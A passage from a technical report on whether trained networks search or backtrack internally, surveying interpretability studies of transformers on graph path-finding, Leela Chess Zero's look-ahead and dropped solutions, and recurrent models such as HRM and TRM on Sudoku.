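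Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, isolated this difficulty with a star-shaped tree. Several arms of equal length leave a central start, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The path can be found by examining all the arms and picking the right one, or by following the single path back from the goal. The networks they trained to write the path forwards learned neither method. They picked the first node at chance, then followed its arm. When given a random first node instead, they nearly always followed its arm to the end, whether or not the goal was there. Training the networks to write the path in reverse, with "no planning required", improved performance greatly.

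Brinkmann and colleagues' network also writes forwards, yet it learned to climb first. Training probably explains the difference. During training, a network sees the correct earlier nodes of each answer, so on a star it can find every node after the first by looking up one link. Only the first node requires the climb. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that small changes, such as hiding some of those earlier nodes, let standard transformers learn the task, though less reliably as the stars grew. Random trees have forks at many distances from the goal, so a network can learn to solve easy problems before harder ones.

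The closest later study is *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026). The researchers trained small transformers on stars with arms of one fixed length, asking only for the first node. The transformers learned to look ahead at most three steps. In networks that solved stars with three or more arms, attention concentrated on the path backward from goal to start, much as deduction heads would produce. In networks that failed, attention was spread evenly. Xu and colleagues also call this "backtracking". Their result supports the earlier account but tests it less strictly, because they rely on attention patterns without interventions.

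Their two-armed stars are more interesting for the proposed test. The network that succeeded on them still spread its attention evenly. They suggest that it follows one arm forwards and, if that arm misses the goal, picks the other by elimination, without needing "backtracking". As this report uses the term, switching arms like that would be backtracking. But a network that examined both arms at once would spread its attention just as evenly, and nobody has shown which method this network uses.

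### Learning to climb

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees, provided that it writes out the path from goal to root. For the harder version of the task, it writes that path and then the same path from root to goal. One of its two attention heads finds the next node, and the other keeps track of the stage and switches direction at the root. The switch retracts nothing, because the second half repeats the first in reverse.

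The proof tracks the weights as gradient descent trains them from zero. It shows that training can make the error arbitrarily small, and that this result also holds for trees outside the training set. The setting is simpler than Brinkmann and colleagues' in two ways. Each link arrives as a single unit, so the network doesn't have to join parent and child, and the training answers include the steps of the climb. The six-layer network learned the climb even though it was trained only on forward paths, which the proof doesn't explain.

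The mathematics does make it easy to see where a choice would enter. For the plain climb from goal to root, training drives the head towards giving a score of α to the link whose child is the current node, and 0 to everything else. Among n entries, the share of attention on that link is

e^α / (e^α + n − 1)

With 17 entries, this is 0.90 when α is 5 and 0.999 when α is 10, so the head copies one parent almost exactly. If the current node had two parents, both links would score α, each would get about half of the attention, and the head would write a blend of the two parents. To continue the climb, the network would then need a way to follow both parents or pick one.

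## A transformer that finds paths in graphs

A network that works back from the goal never has to choose between routes in a tree, because each node has at most one parent. In most graphs a node can have several parents, so the network has to pick one or keep track of them all. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, by Saparov and colleagues, studies small transformers trained on graphs of this kind.

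Each puzzle lists the links of a directed acyclic graph and gives a start and a goal. Links in such a graph run one way and never form a loop. The network has to name the next vertex (node) on a route from start to goal. The task is a simple form of proof search. If each link is a statement such as "if Alice is a mammal, Alice is warm-blooded", a route from "Alice is a mammal" to "Alice can shiver" is a proof.

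### Making shortcuts useless

Saparov and colleagues measure difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps a solver must look ahead to know which branch is right:

lookahead = min( length of the path to the goal, length of the longest other branch )

The definition uses the minimum because a solver can also work by elimination. In the small maze from earlier, the path from S to G has three links and the dead end has two. A solver can eliminate the dead end by following it for two links, which leaves only the correct branch, so the lookahead is 2.

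Random graphs are poor training material because they rarely require much lookahead. In random graphs of up to 41 vertices, the lookahead is usually 1 or 2 and almost never above 6. The researchers built "balanced" graphs so that every lookahead was equally common. They started with a path of the chosen length and attached one or more wrong branches, each at least as long, so that ruling out the wrong branches would take at least as many steps as following the right one. A network could still have identified the start as the only vertex that no link leads to, so they usually added a chain leading into it. They also added vertices with random links and shuffled all the vertex numbers.

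The main network has six layers with one attention head each and was trained on 883 million examples. Unlike in Brinkmann and colleagues' network, every token can receive information from any other, wherever it is in the list. The network often failed at a lookahead of 5 when trained on random graphs, but when trained on balanced graphs it was nearly perfect on balanced, random and star-shaped graphs.

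### Doubling the range

Saparov and colleagues propose that the network uses *exponential path merging*. Each vertex keeps a set of the vertices it can reach, and each layer joins sets together. Take a chain of nine vertices, 1 → 2 → … → 9. In layer 1, each vertex adds the vertex it links to. In every later layer, each vertex v looks up the farthest vertex in its set, u, and adds u's set to its own:

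R(v) ← R(v) ∪ R(u)

| After layer | Vertex 1 can reach | Vertex 3 can reach | Vertex 5 can reach | Range in links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 2 |
| 3 | 2–5 | 4–7 | 6–9 | 4 |
| 4 | 2–9 | 4–9 | 6–9 | 8 |

In layer 3, vertex 1 copies vertex 3's set, which already extends to vertex 5. In layer 4, it copies vertex 5's set, which extends to vertex 9. The range after l layers is 2^(l−1) links, so six layers could cover 32 links. A network that followed one link per layer would need eight layers for this chain, plus one to join up the links.

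The sets also solve the problem of a vertex with two parents, because a blend of both works as the union of two sets, though not as the next step of a single path.

### Recovering the algorithm from the network

To find out whether the network does this, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed its computation separately for each input. Working back from the last layer, they set each attention weight to zero or to a large value and marked the connections that mattered to the answer. They then replaced vertex numbers in the input one at a time to see which ones each marked connection depended on. Finally, they chained together the connections that earlier ones could account for. They counted an input as explained only if every vertex on the correct path was linked by an unbroken series of merges to the last token, where the network gives its answer.

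They did this for 2,000 new graphs, 100 for each lookahead. The analysis found path merging in almost all the examples from the trained networks but not in a network with random weights. This control matters because a flexible analysis could find chains of merges in almost any network. The researchers acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out the trained networks also using other methods.

The distances between merging vertices are further evidence. In 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9, vertices on the correct path copied mostly from the vertex one step before them in layers 1 and 2, two steps before in layer 3 and four steps before in layer 4. These are the distances that doubling requires. The direction of copying also shows that this network works backwards, with each vertex storing the vertices that lead to it instead of those it leads to. The pattern was less clear in a network trained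 only on lookaheads up to 12, where some layers apparently worked forwards and others backwards.

Many merges are incomplete, joining smaller sets than the layer has available. Suppose vertex 1 gained only vertex 4, and not 5, in layer 3 of the example. In layer 4 it could then add vertex 4's set, which extends to 8, but it would miss 9. The network can still find paths despite incomplete merges because it has more layers than its training graphs require.

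This probably explains why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. Six layers are enough for longer paths, since the same design handled lookaheads up to 20 when trained on them. The network learned enough merging for the distances it had seen, whereas a rule written by a programmer would also have worked for longer ones.

### Larger graphs and larger networks

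Path merging is efficient, but training produces it less often as graphs grow. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as that size increased. When they kept the maximum at 31 vertices and used larger networks, the networks reached a plateau of mediocre performance sooner but didn't consistently need less training to get past it and solve the task. Large graphs remained difficult even when the networks wrote out a depth-first search.

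A path through 31 vertices has at most 30 links. Five merges after the first layer could cover that many, so the networks probably have enough layers. The difficulty seems to be in learning the method. But these networks are tiny compared with language models, and the researchers leave open the possibility that much larger ones, or training that starts with easier graphs, would do better.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) show in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* how the choice of training graphs can lead a network to learn the wrong method. Their networks had to decide which pairs of vertices are connected by a path. A two-layer transformer trained on random graphs was almost perfect on new random graphs, but it failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-vertex chains because it had learned to rely on how many links each vertex has. In their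 simplified transformer, L layers can detect connections between vertices at most 3^L links apart. Each layer triples the range, rather than doubling it, because attention multiplies three copies of the table of connections. Training favours the correct algorithm when most training graphs fit within this range, and favours counting links when many exceed it. Limiting the training graphs to those within range fixed the problem in standard transformers too.

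### Search without a wrong turn

Suppose the small maze's corridors all run one way, outwards from S. Two layers of merging show that A can reach only B, while C can reach D and G, so the next step is C. The network computes where the dead end leads in the same way as it computes the route, but doesn't use the result for the dead end.

The answers to the first two of the four questions are no. Nothing favours A or C until the sets are complete, so there is no early commitment. The network never withdraws anything, because the sets only grow. Without a commitment, there is nothing for a failure to cancel or another route to replace.

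The evidence for the second answer is less direct than it looks. The reconstruction kept only merges and copies from vertices reachable from the start or the goal and discarded every other attention operation, which could have included some that erased part of a set. The network probably doesn't need to erase anything, since merges account for almost all the answers, but the analysis didn't test for erasure.

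Saparov and colleagues call this search, and it fits the working definition. The vertices that follow the start are the candidates, the sets show which of them lead to the goal, and the network chooses one that does. The method also works on graphs the network was not trained on, including graphs with several plausible wrong branches. If examining all the branches at once ruled it out as search, breadth-first search would be ruled out too.

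The proposed test classes it as propagation, and there is also a good case for that. Every vertex follows the same rule, and the algorithm could build all its sets before it had a goal. Most of those sets concern vertices irrelevant to the question. The only choice comes at the end and amounts to looking up one entry in a finished table. Ma and Sojoudi describe graph search as choosing among alternatives, remembering what has been explored and backtracking when a branch fails. By that description, a network that merges paths does little more than choose.

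However, path merging doesn't quite fit the definition of propagation either, because propagation only passes information between neighbours, and in layer 4 of the example, vertex 1 reads directly from vertex 5, which is not its neighbour.

An experiment could settle part of the disagreement by testing whether the network builds its table without regard to the goal. One could let the network run for a few layers, then replace the goal in its activations with another vertex. If it then gave the right next step for the new goal, propagation followed by a lookup would be a fair description. If it failed, the earlier merges must have depended on the old goal, and "search" would fit better. Either way, the network makes no wrong turns in solving problems that a walker could solve only by risking them. So either this is search, and the necessity claim is false of a trained network as well as of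 A\*, or networks can solve search problems without searching.

### Why a fixed number of layers favours merging

A transformer with six layers can perform only six rounds of computation before it produces its next token. Suppose the correct path has eight links and there is a dead end of the same length. A depth-first search that enters the dead end first makes 24 moves, or 17 if it can jump straight back to the junction. Merging needs only four rounds, however many dead ends there are. A network could still try a short branch and abandon it within six layers, but it would quickly run out of layers if it could start each branch only after the previous one failed.

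*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers can decide whether two vertices in a graph are connected if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Under standard conjectures about computational complexity, no fixed number of layers is enough for graphs of every size. The paper's construction needs two more layers each time the number of vertices doubles. With 32 layers it can handle graphs of up to 128 vertices, and with 80 layers, up to 2.1 billion.

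Adding width is a much less efficient way to make up for missing layers. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) gives a matching lower bound, again under a conjecture: the number of layers has to grow at least logarithmically with the graph's size unless the width grows almost as fast as the graph. The ability to read from distant vertices is also essential. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that graph networks of modest width, which pass messages only along links, need depth that grows as a power of the graph's size. Such networks can't take the shortcut of merging distant sets.

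These theorems are about what a network can compute, so they don't show what it will learn to compute in training. They do explain why a network that has to answer in one pass would gain little from learning to backtrack.

More layers can also reduce the backtracking that a network does in writing. Ma and Sojoudi construct transformers that write out a depth-first search but first check, in parallel, which branches reach the goal within a certain distance. With k layers, for k of at least 3, this distance is

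1 + 2^(k−3)

or 2 links for three layers and 9 for six. The parallel check does the same job as propagation in a constraint solver. It doesn't guarantee a short search on every graph, because the goal may be farther away than the network can see.

### Running the same layers again

A *looped transformer* repeats one block of layers, so it can run more rounds of computation without more weights. This removes the fixed limit on depth and could let the network try one branch after another. But so far, the looped networks trained on graphs seem to use the extra rounds to extend paths.

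Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied a simplified network that triples its range with every loop. After training with three loops on chains of four vertices, it handled chains of 16 vertices perfectly with six loops, but not with fewer or more. It missed real connections with fewer loops and reported false ones between separate chains with more, because training had left a slight bias towards treating everything as connected, which each loop compounded. The repeated rule cannot remove a false connection, whereas a network that could retract its mistakes might use the extra loops to correct them.

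Merging needs few loops in principle. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proves that a simplified looped transformer can decide which vertices are reachable in a number of loops that grows only logarithmically with the size of the graph. But in *Inside the Loop* (2026), trained networks that had to follow a chain of links mostly took about one step per loop when they had enough loops and packed several steps into a loop when they didn't. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) found that progress can vary from loop to loop within the same network, even though every loop uses the same weights.

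Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, found a similar pattern in networks that had to combine a list of operations in order. Standard transformers learned to combine the operations in parallel, while looped ones worked through the list from the beginning. The number of items they solved per loop was close to the length of the list divided by the number of loops in training. When there were as many loops as items, they solved exactly one item per loop.

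So the design of the network affects whether training finds the parallel method. But a network that works in order isn't necessarily backtracking, and the tasks in these three studies have no dead ends. A fairer test would be to train a looped network on balanced graphs, give it many more loops than merging requires, and measure whether longer dead ends delay its answer.

### Several routes in one thought

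Language models usually reason by writing words, and each word commits them to something. A method called Coconut avoids this by feeding the model's last activations straight back in as the next input. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that these *continuous thoughts* allow a two-layer transformer to explore a graph in parallel. If V_c is the set of vertices within c steps of the start, and u_v is the vector that stands for vertex v, then the thought after c steps is

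t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over every v in V_c

This is a *superposition*, a single vector that holds several alternatives at once. In the small maze, the first thought is (S + A + C)/√3 and the second is (S + A + B + C + D)/√5. The third adds the goal, G. The dead end at B is still in the sum at that point, but it does no harm because the network only has to identify which of two possible destinations is present.

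In this construction, the number of thoughts needed equals the graph's diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest paths between its vertices. If a transformer of fixed depth writes ordinary tokens instead, the best known method takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of vertices. Zhu and colleagues explain this difference in much the same terms as the proposed test. They say that a model has to pick one branch when it writes a token, so it either guesses greedily or has to backtrack, while a continuous thought can keep all the branches.

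They also trained a two-layer network this way, and it was almost perfect on questions that required three or four steps. A network of the same size that wrote its steps in tokens got about 75% right, where guessing would get 50%, and one with twelve layers got 83%. The trained thoughts gave more weight to the vertices just reached, and most to those on the way to the goal. This looks like evaluation, but the network still gave weight to several routes, and the drop in an old vertex's weight need not mean that the network had rejected it.

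Later experiments suggest caution about such readings. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 with Coconut and found the same apparent breadth-first pattern. They also found it in a control model that had fixed extra tokens instead of thoughts fed back from one step to the next. Removing the thoughts from the Coconut model lowered its accuracy on graph questions only slightly, from 98.0% to 97.8%.

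Whether a model relies on its thoughts seems to depend on how it was trained. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found that removing the thoughts cut the accuracy of fine-tuned models by at most one percentage point, because those models had learned to get the answer directly from the question. Removing them from a two-layer model trained from scratch cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. That model's thoughts gave substantial weight to both the correct next vertex and its wrong neighbours, as Zhu and colleagues found in their own network, which was also trained from scratch.

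Width mattered more than depth for this. Among models with about 15 million weights, those with two wide layers scored 96.0%, while those with twelve narrow layers scored 72.4%. This makes sense if the models store their alternatives side by side, since each additional route needs room in the same vector.

Removing whole thoughts shows that the model needs them, but not that it needs the wrong neighbours they contain. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues could test whether it does by subtracting only the vectors for vertices that the model will not use. If accuracy fell on questions where one of those vertices had seemed as promising as the right one, the model would be relying on alternatives it had kept. If accuracy did not fall, the wrong neighbours would be a by-product, and the model might have chosen its route much earlier than its thoughts suggest.

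## A chess network that finds the right move and drops it

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search. The network proposes moves and estimates who is winning. The tree search, which is ordinary code outside the network, uses these outputs to explore many continuations before the program plays. Nobody disputes that this code searches, but it is harder to tell whether the *policy network* does so on its own. The policy network gives every legal move a probability after a single pass, so any looking ahead has to happen between its layers.

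The network plays well without the outer search. A bot that used only a Leela policy network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs. The version researchers have studied is a transformer with 15 layers. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and every square can receive information from every other. It scores a move using the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

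### A future move stored on its square

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a much smaller one does not. In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook move while it is still choosing the knight move. The researchers guessed that it would represent the rook move on h4, the square where the rook will land.

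They tested this by activation patching, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from a run on a slightly changed board. The change, such as an extra pawn, spoiled the winning move but barely affected the smaller network's choice. They measured the effect in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right first move. Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

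One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's 4,095 other connections together. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

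This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. But Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle. They list as a limitation that they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is "what one might call search".

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, investigated that question using puzzles with two good lines, each of which the network chooses about half the time. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, so the network uses later moves from both lines. However, because the probabilities of all moves add up to one, weakening one line raises the other's probability even if the network scores them separately. Cruz also concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

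### Reading a move after every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the same network would choose if it stopped early. They adapted the *logit lens*, a method from work on language models that feeds the activations of a middle layer into the network's output stage. Leela rescales its activations within every layer, so they could not skip the remaining layers. Instead, they zeroed what the later layers would add and kept the rescaling. This gives a probability for every legal move after every layer, without training a probe.

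In one puzzle, the player can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table shows that move and two others across the layers, numbered 0 to 14.

| After layer | Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | Queen takes h2 | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.01% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.06% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
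| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The winning move leads after every layer except the last. The network then plays the retreat, which loses.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the right first move is the network's top choice after some intermediate layer but not in the output. They searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles for difficult ones of this kind. To ensure that the network could finish the line, they kept only puzzles where it gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones were on the board. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and similar filtering yielded 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

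These numbers don't show how often the network forgets solutions in general, because the filters favour hard puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 88.6%, and the other figures for that set imply that it forgot the solutions to about 450.

Of the 8,648, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. Most of the dropped solutions (87.3%) involve a sacrifice, while the network chooses a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases.

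"Some intermediate layer" is a generous criterion, because the right move can rank first at any of many layers for a reason unrelated to why it is right. In the example, it already ranks first after layer 0, when the network can hardly have worked out a mate. The early layers favor captures, and this move is a capture.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles usable for this test. In attention head L12H12, the single connection between the two landing squares mattered more than the other 4,095 together in 61.6% of cases. Their probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

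None of this shows that look-ahead put the right move in the lead in the first place. To test that, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move led after layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 connection removed the move from the lead in 29.9% of them, while cutting all the head's other connections did so in 9.8%. Also cutting the matching connection in a second head raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. They treat these figures as lower bounds because the information can travel by other paths. Still, for more than half of these puzzles, they have not shown that look-ahead put the right move in the lead.

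### A learned preference for safety

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the last feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, could have displaced it.

To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed hand-written measures of qualities such as king safety from an older chess program, Stockfish 8. For a measure c, they calculated

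Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)], summed over every legal move m

where π(m) is the probability of move m at a given layer. The early and middle layers tend to favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues call these tendencies *safety priors*, meaning preferences that the network learned from ordinary games and applies before considering the details of a position.

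They then added a vector to the activations at layer 13 that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In the broader set, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, a much larger gain than random vectors produced.

With the same vector applied, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the broader set that it had not solved at any layer, so the vector does more than recover answers the network had already found. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so making the network more aggressive will lead it to some solutions it had never found. The experiment supports the claim that a preference for safety makes the network drop many solutions, but Sandmann and colleagues have no precise account of how the network implements that preference.

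The network's training targets would have favored the right move on the forgotten puzzles, so choosing the safe move was an error. When the researchers ran the tree search that produces those targets on every forgotten puzzle, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits. But such positions are probably too rare for training to have corrected a preference for safe moves that usually helps. The last layer does improve play in general: in a tournament between the layers, the moves read after layer 13 earned an Elo rating of 1670, and the full network earned 2268.

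### Was the dropped move ever a commitment?

All of this depends on the logit lens, which has known faults. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that, in language models, its readings systematically favour some words more than the final layer does. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) warns that its readings of early layers are hard to trust, because the output stage was built to decode only the last layer. The *tuned lens* is meant to fix this by training a translator for each layer to predict the final output. But Sandmann and colleagues point out that such training would penalise a layer for disagreeing with the final output, and those disagreements are what they wanted to study.

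The late readings are unlikely to be noise. The moves read after each layer get stronger with depth, from 609 Elo after layer 0 to 1117 after layer 11 and 1670 after layer 13. Whether the method should keep certain constants from the later layers is debatable, but the choice changed the solve rate by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer, and the network dropped the right move on nearly the same puzzles either way. Cutting the look-ahead connection also changed the late readings as one would expect if they depended on look-ahead.

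The leading moves read from a network's layers could still be misleading about whether it is searching. In a puzzle that the network solves, Black sacrifices a knight on g3, a pawn takes it, and Black's rook gives mate on h6. The knight sacrifice is the leading move after layers 6 to 8, a queen check that loses the queen after layers 9 and 10, the knight sacrifice after layer 11, the rook's move to h6 after layer 12, and the knight sacrifice again from layer 13 on. This sequence looks very much like a player trying out ideas and coming back to the first one.

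However, the rook move that is the top choice after layer 12 is also the third and last move of the winning line. If the network stores future moves on their landing squares, as Jenner and colleagues found, the output stage may score a planned mate as if it were a move to play immediately. Sandmann and colleagues instead interpret the rook move as an ordinary attacking move. One could compare the two explanations by checking whether, across many puzzles, the third move of the winning line tends to become the top choice just before the first one does.

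Even an accurate reading of a layer need not show that the network has committed to a move. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that the method shows which information is present at a layer, not what the model uses. Suppose that a move's score is a running total, in which look-ahead adds 3 points to a sacrifice and the preference for safety adds 4 to a retreat. If look-ahead comes first, the sacrifice leads until the last step, whereas the retreat leads throughout if safety comes first. The output is the same either way, and the network never makes a decision and reverses it, because the sacrifice leads only when the safety points have not yet been added.

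Rescaling makes the real network more complicated than this, but the problem remains. No one has found anything in Leela like the winner-takes-all kernels that suppress the losing direction in the Sokoban network. In the 2,068 puzzles used to test the connection, the median probability of the right move after layer 13 was 0.39, which looks more like a narrow lead than a commitment. The 88.3% in the example is more plausibly a commitment.

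An intervention could test this by replacing the leading move at layer 12 with another and measuring what the later layers add. If they build on the new leader and suppress its rivals, the original lead was a commitment. It was not a commitment if they add the same amounts as before, because what they add then does not depend on which move leads.

### Displaced without failing

If the stronger leads count as commitments, the network withdraws them by playing a different move. But it doesn't discard the line of play behind the right move. In the example, cutting the L12H12 connection lowered the right move's probability in the output from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead was still supporting that move after another had overtaken it.

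Sandmann and colleagues looked at puzzles where the network found the right move and then dropped it. They gave the network the position after the right move and the position after the move it chose instead. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move. These estimates came from separate runs, so the network did not have them when it chose. At the puzzle position itself, its average estimate of the chance of winning was only 21.6%.

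The late layers might be wrongly calculating that the sacrifice fails. The timing makes this less likely, because the last feed-forward step cannot gather new information from other squares about the opponent's replies. But an earlier attention step could have delivered that information. A fairer test would use pairs of boards where the same sacrifice works on one and fails on the other. A general preference for safety would lower the move's score about equally on both boards, whereas a failure signal would lower it mainly on the board where the sacrifice fails.

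On the present evidence, the chess network retracts a move without backtracking. In the Sokoban network's backtrack level, the bad route lost support because of a wall, whereas here a learned preference displaces a good move. At least in the example, the network also doesn't return to an alternative it had left open earlier, since the queen's retreat never had more than 0.13% probability before layer 13.

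The outer tree search makes the correction that the network does not make internally. When the program is limited to examining one position, it plays the network's top move and solves none of the forgotten puzzles. With 8 positions it solves 53.7%, and with 800 it solves 97.8%. The search follows a move, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and changes its choice based on those evaluations.

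The network may be searching when it looks ahead, so forgotten puzzles are not a clean counterexample to the sufficiency claim. But the revision is not evidence that it is searching. A network with no look-ahead could rank the same sacrifice first because its earlier layers score captures highly, then drop it because its later layers score safe moves higher. Its readings would show the same change, and some of the forgotten puzzles may have arisen this way. A revision could be evidence of search only if it depended on what the network had computed about the plan's consequences.

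## Recurrent models that rewrite their answers to Sudokus, mazes and questions

The chess network runs through its layers only once. Another family of networks runs the same few layers repeatedly. Researchers can read a complete answer after every round, so they can see when a digit in a Sudoku changes. They have described such changes as depth-first search, backtracking, guessing and refinement, sometimes in the same network.

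These answers are complete from the first round, so they aren't partial plans in the sense used so far. The four questions still apply, because the network can commit to a digit or an answer and later withdraw it.

### A full grid after every round

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million weights, in a paper of the same name. For Sudoku, they trained it from scratch on 1,000 puzzles and reshuffled versions of them.

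HRM has two modules, both small transformers. The low-level module updates its state twice, then the high-level module updates its state once, and this cycle runs twice. An output stage then reads a digit for each of the 81 cells from the high-level state. This is one *segment*. The next segment starts from the last one's final states, and there can be up to 16 segments. Training compares the answer after every segment with the solution and corrects that segment alone, so a segment learns to improve whatever state it receives.

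HRM solves 55.0% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus. Wang and colleagues measure a puzzle's difficulty by how many times a conventional solver has to take back a guess, which averages 22 per puzzle. That average describes only the conventional solver, and HRM might not take back any guesses.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, in which a single network of two layers does both jobs. It holds a current answer y and a working state z, alongside the puzzle x:

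z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

It repeats this three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. TRM's Sudoku version has 5 million weights and solves 87.4% of the same test set. Jolicoeur-Martineau decoded HRM's two states into digits and found that the high-level state is the current answer, while the low-level state doesn't correspond to a solution. When TRM carried only one state from round to round, its score fell to 71.9%, probably because that state had to hold both the answer and the working.

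Neither design has a separate place to store earlier answers or untried digits, whereas the 1962 theorem prover set aside space on its tape for alternatives. Such a network can keep alternatives only if it has learned to store them in its states.

### What the first pictures showed

To see how HRM reaches its answers, Wang and colleagues took the two states at each timestep, ran the high-level module once more and decoded the result. They published the grids for a few example puzzles, with changed digits in grey and broken rules in red. They wrote that in Sudoku the network appears to explore possible solutions and backtrack at dead ends, much like a depth-first search. In mazes, they wrote, it appears to explore several paths at once, eliminate the blocked or inefficient ones, and then refine an outline of the route.

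They present this as preliminary and leave a definitive answer to later work. They didn't count how often such changes happen or intervene on the states to find out what causes the changes. A blog post from MIT's Poggio Lab describes the same kind of intermediate grids, in which rule violations gradually disappear, and draws the opposite conclusion: "The model isn't guessing and checking; it's genuinely refining."

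A network that starts with several paths and removes the bad ones is not backtracking, because, like the slime mould, it never commits to a route. The description of the mazes would therefore not show backtracking even if it were exactly right.

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) prints a record of a real depth-first search on a Sudoku, which is useful to compare with the pictures. At one point, the seventh cell of the top row could hold a 6 or an 8. The solver guesses 6, fills in more than thirty other cells, and then finds a cell that no digit can fill. It takes back the 6 and tries the 8.

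Every cell in HRM's grids has a digit at every reading, so unlike in backtracking, there is no empty cell to run out of candidates and no most recent guess to undo. The network could still be imitating backtracking internally. If so, the digits that followed from a bad guess should tend to change together, while the digits that came before it stay the same. Nobody has reported checking the grids for this pattern.

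A changed digit may also reflect only a tiny change in the network's state. The output stage picks the highest-scoring digit for each cell separately, so such a change can flip a cell where 3 has 51% and 7 has 49%. The scores can also retain useful information that the chosen digits leave out. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026), a version of TRM failed on 469 of 1,000 puzzles, each time producing a full grid that broke the rules. An ordinary backtracking program that could choose only among the network's top four digits for each blank cell then solved 223 of the 469.

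In those 223 puzzles, the right digits were still among the network's leading candidates, but the network had not returned to them. The outside program did, as the outer tree search does for the chess network. The network was only partly responsible for the recoveries, because a backtracking program can solve a Sudoku on its own if it can try all nine digits.

### Changing an answer without testing it

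HRM's training relies on the idea of a *fixed point*, a state that the network's update leaves unchanged. If F is one segment, x the puzzle and z the state, a fixed point z* satisfies

z* = F(z*, x)

Wang and colleagues assume that the network has reached a fixed point, and use this to justify a shortcut that corrects only the last updates of each segment. Jolicoeur-Martineau doubts the assumption, because training applies the shortcut after only four updates, and the residuals in the original paper show that the states are still changing then. Forcing TRM to settle at a fixed point also made training slower and the results worse.

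A made-up example with a single number shows how a process like this can leave one answer for another. Suppose that the number s stands for one cell's state, and that the output is 3 when s is below 0.5 and 7 otherwise. Each pass applies the rule

s ← s + s² + c

and stops s from going above 1. With c = 0.01 and a start at 0, the number changes as follows.

| Pass | s | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 3 |
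| 5 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 3 |
| 15 | 0.46 | 3 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 7 |
| 17 | 1.00 | 7 |

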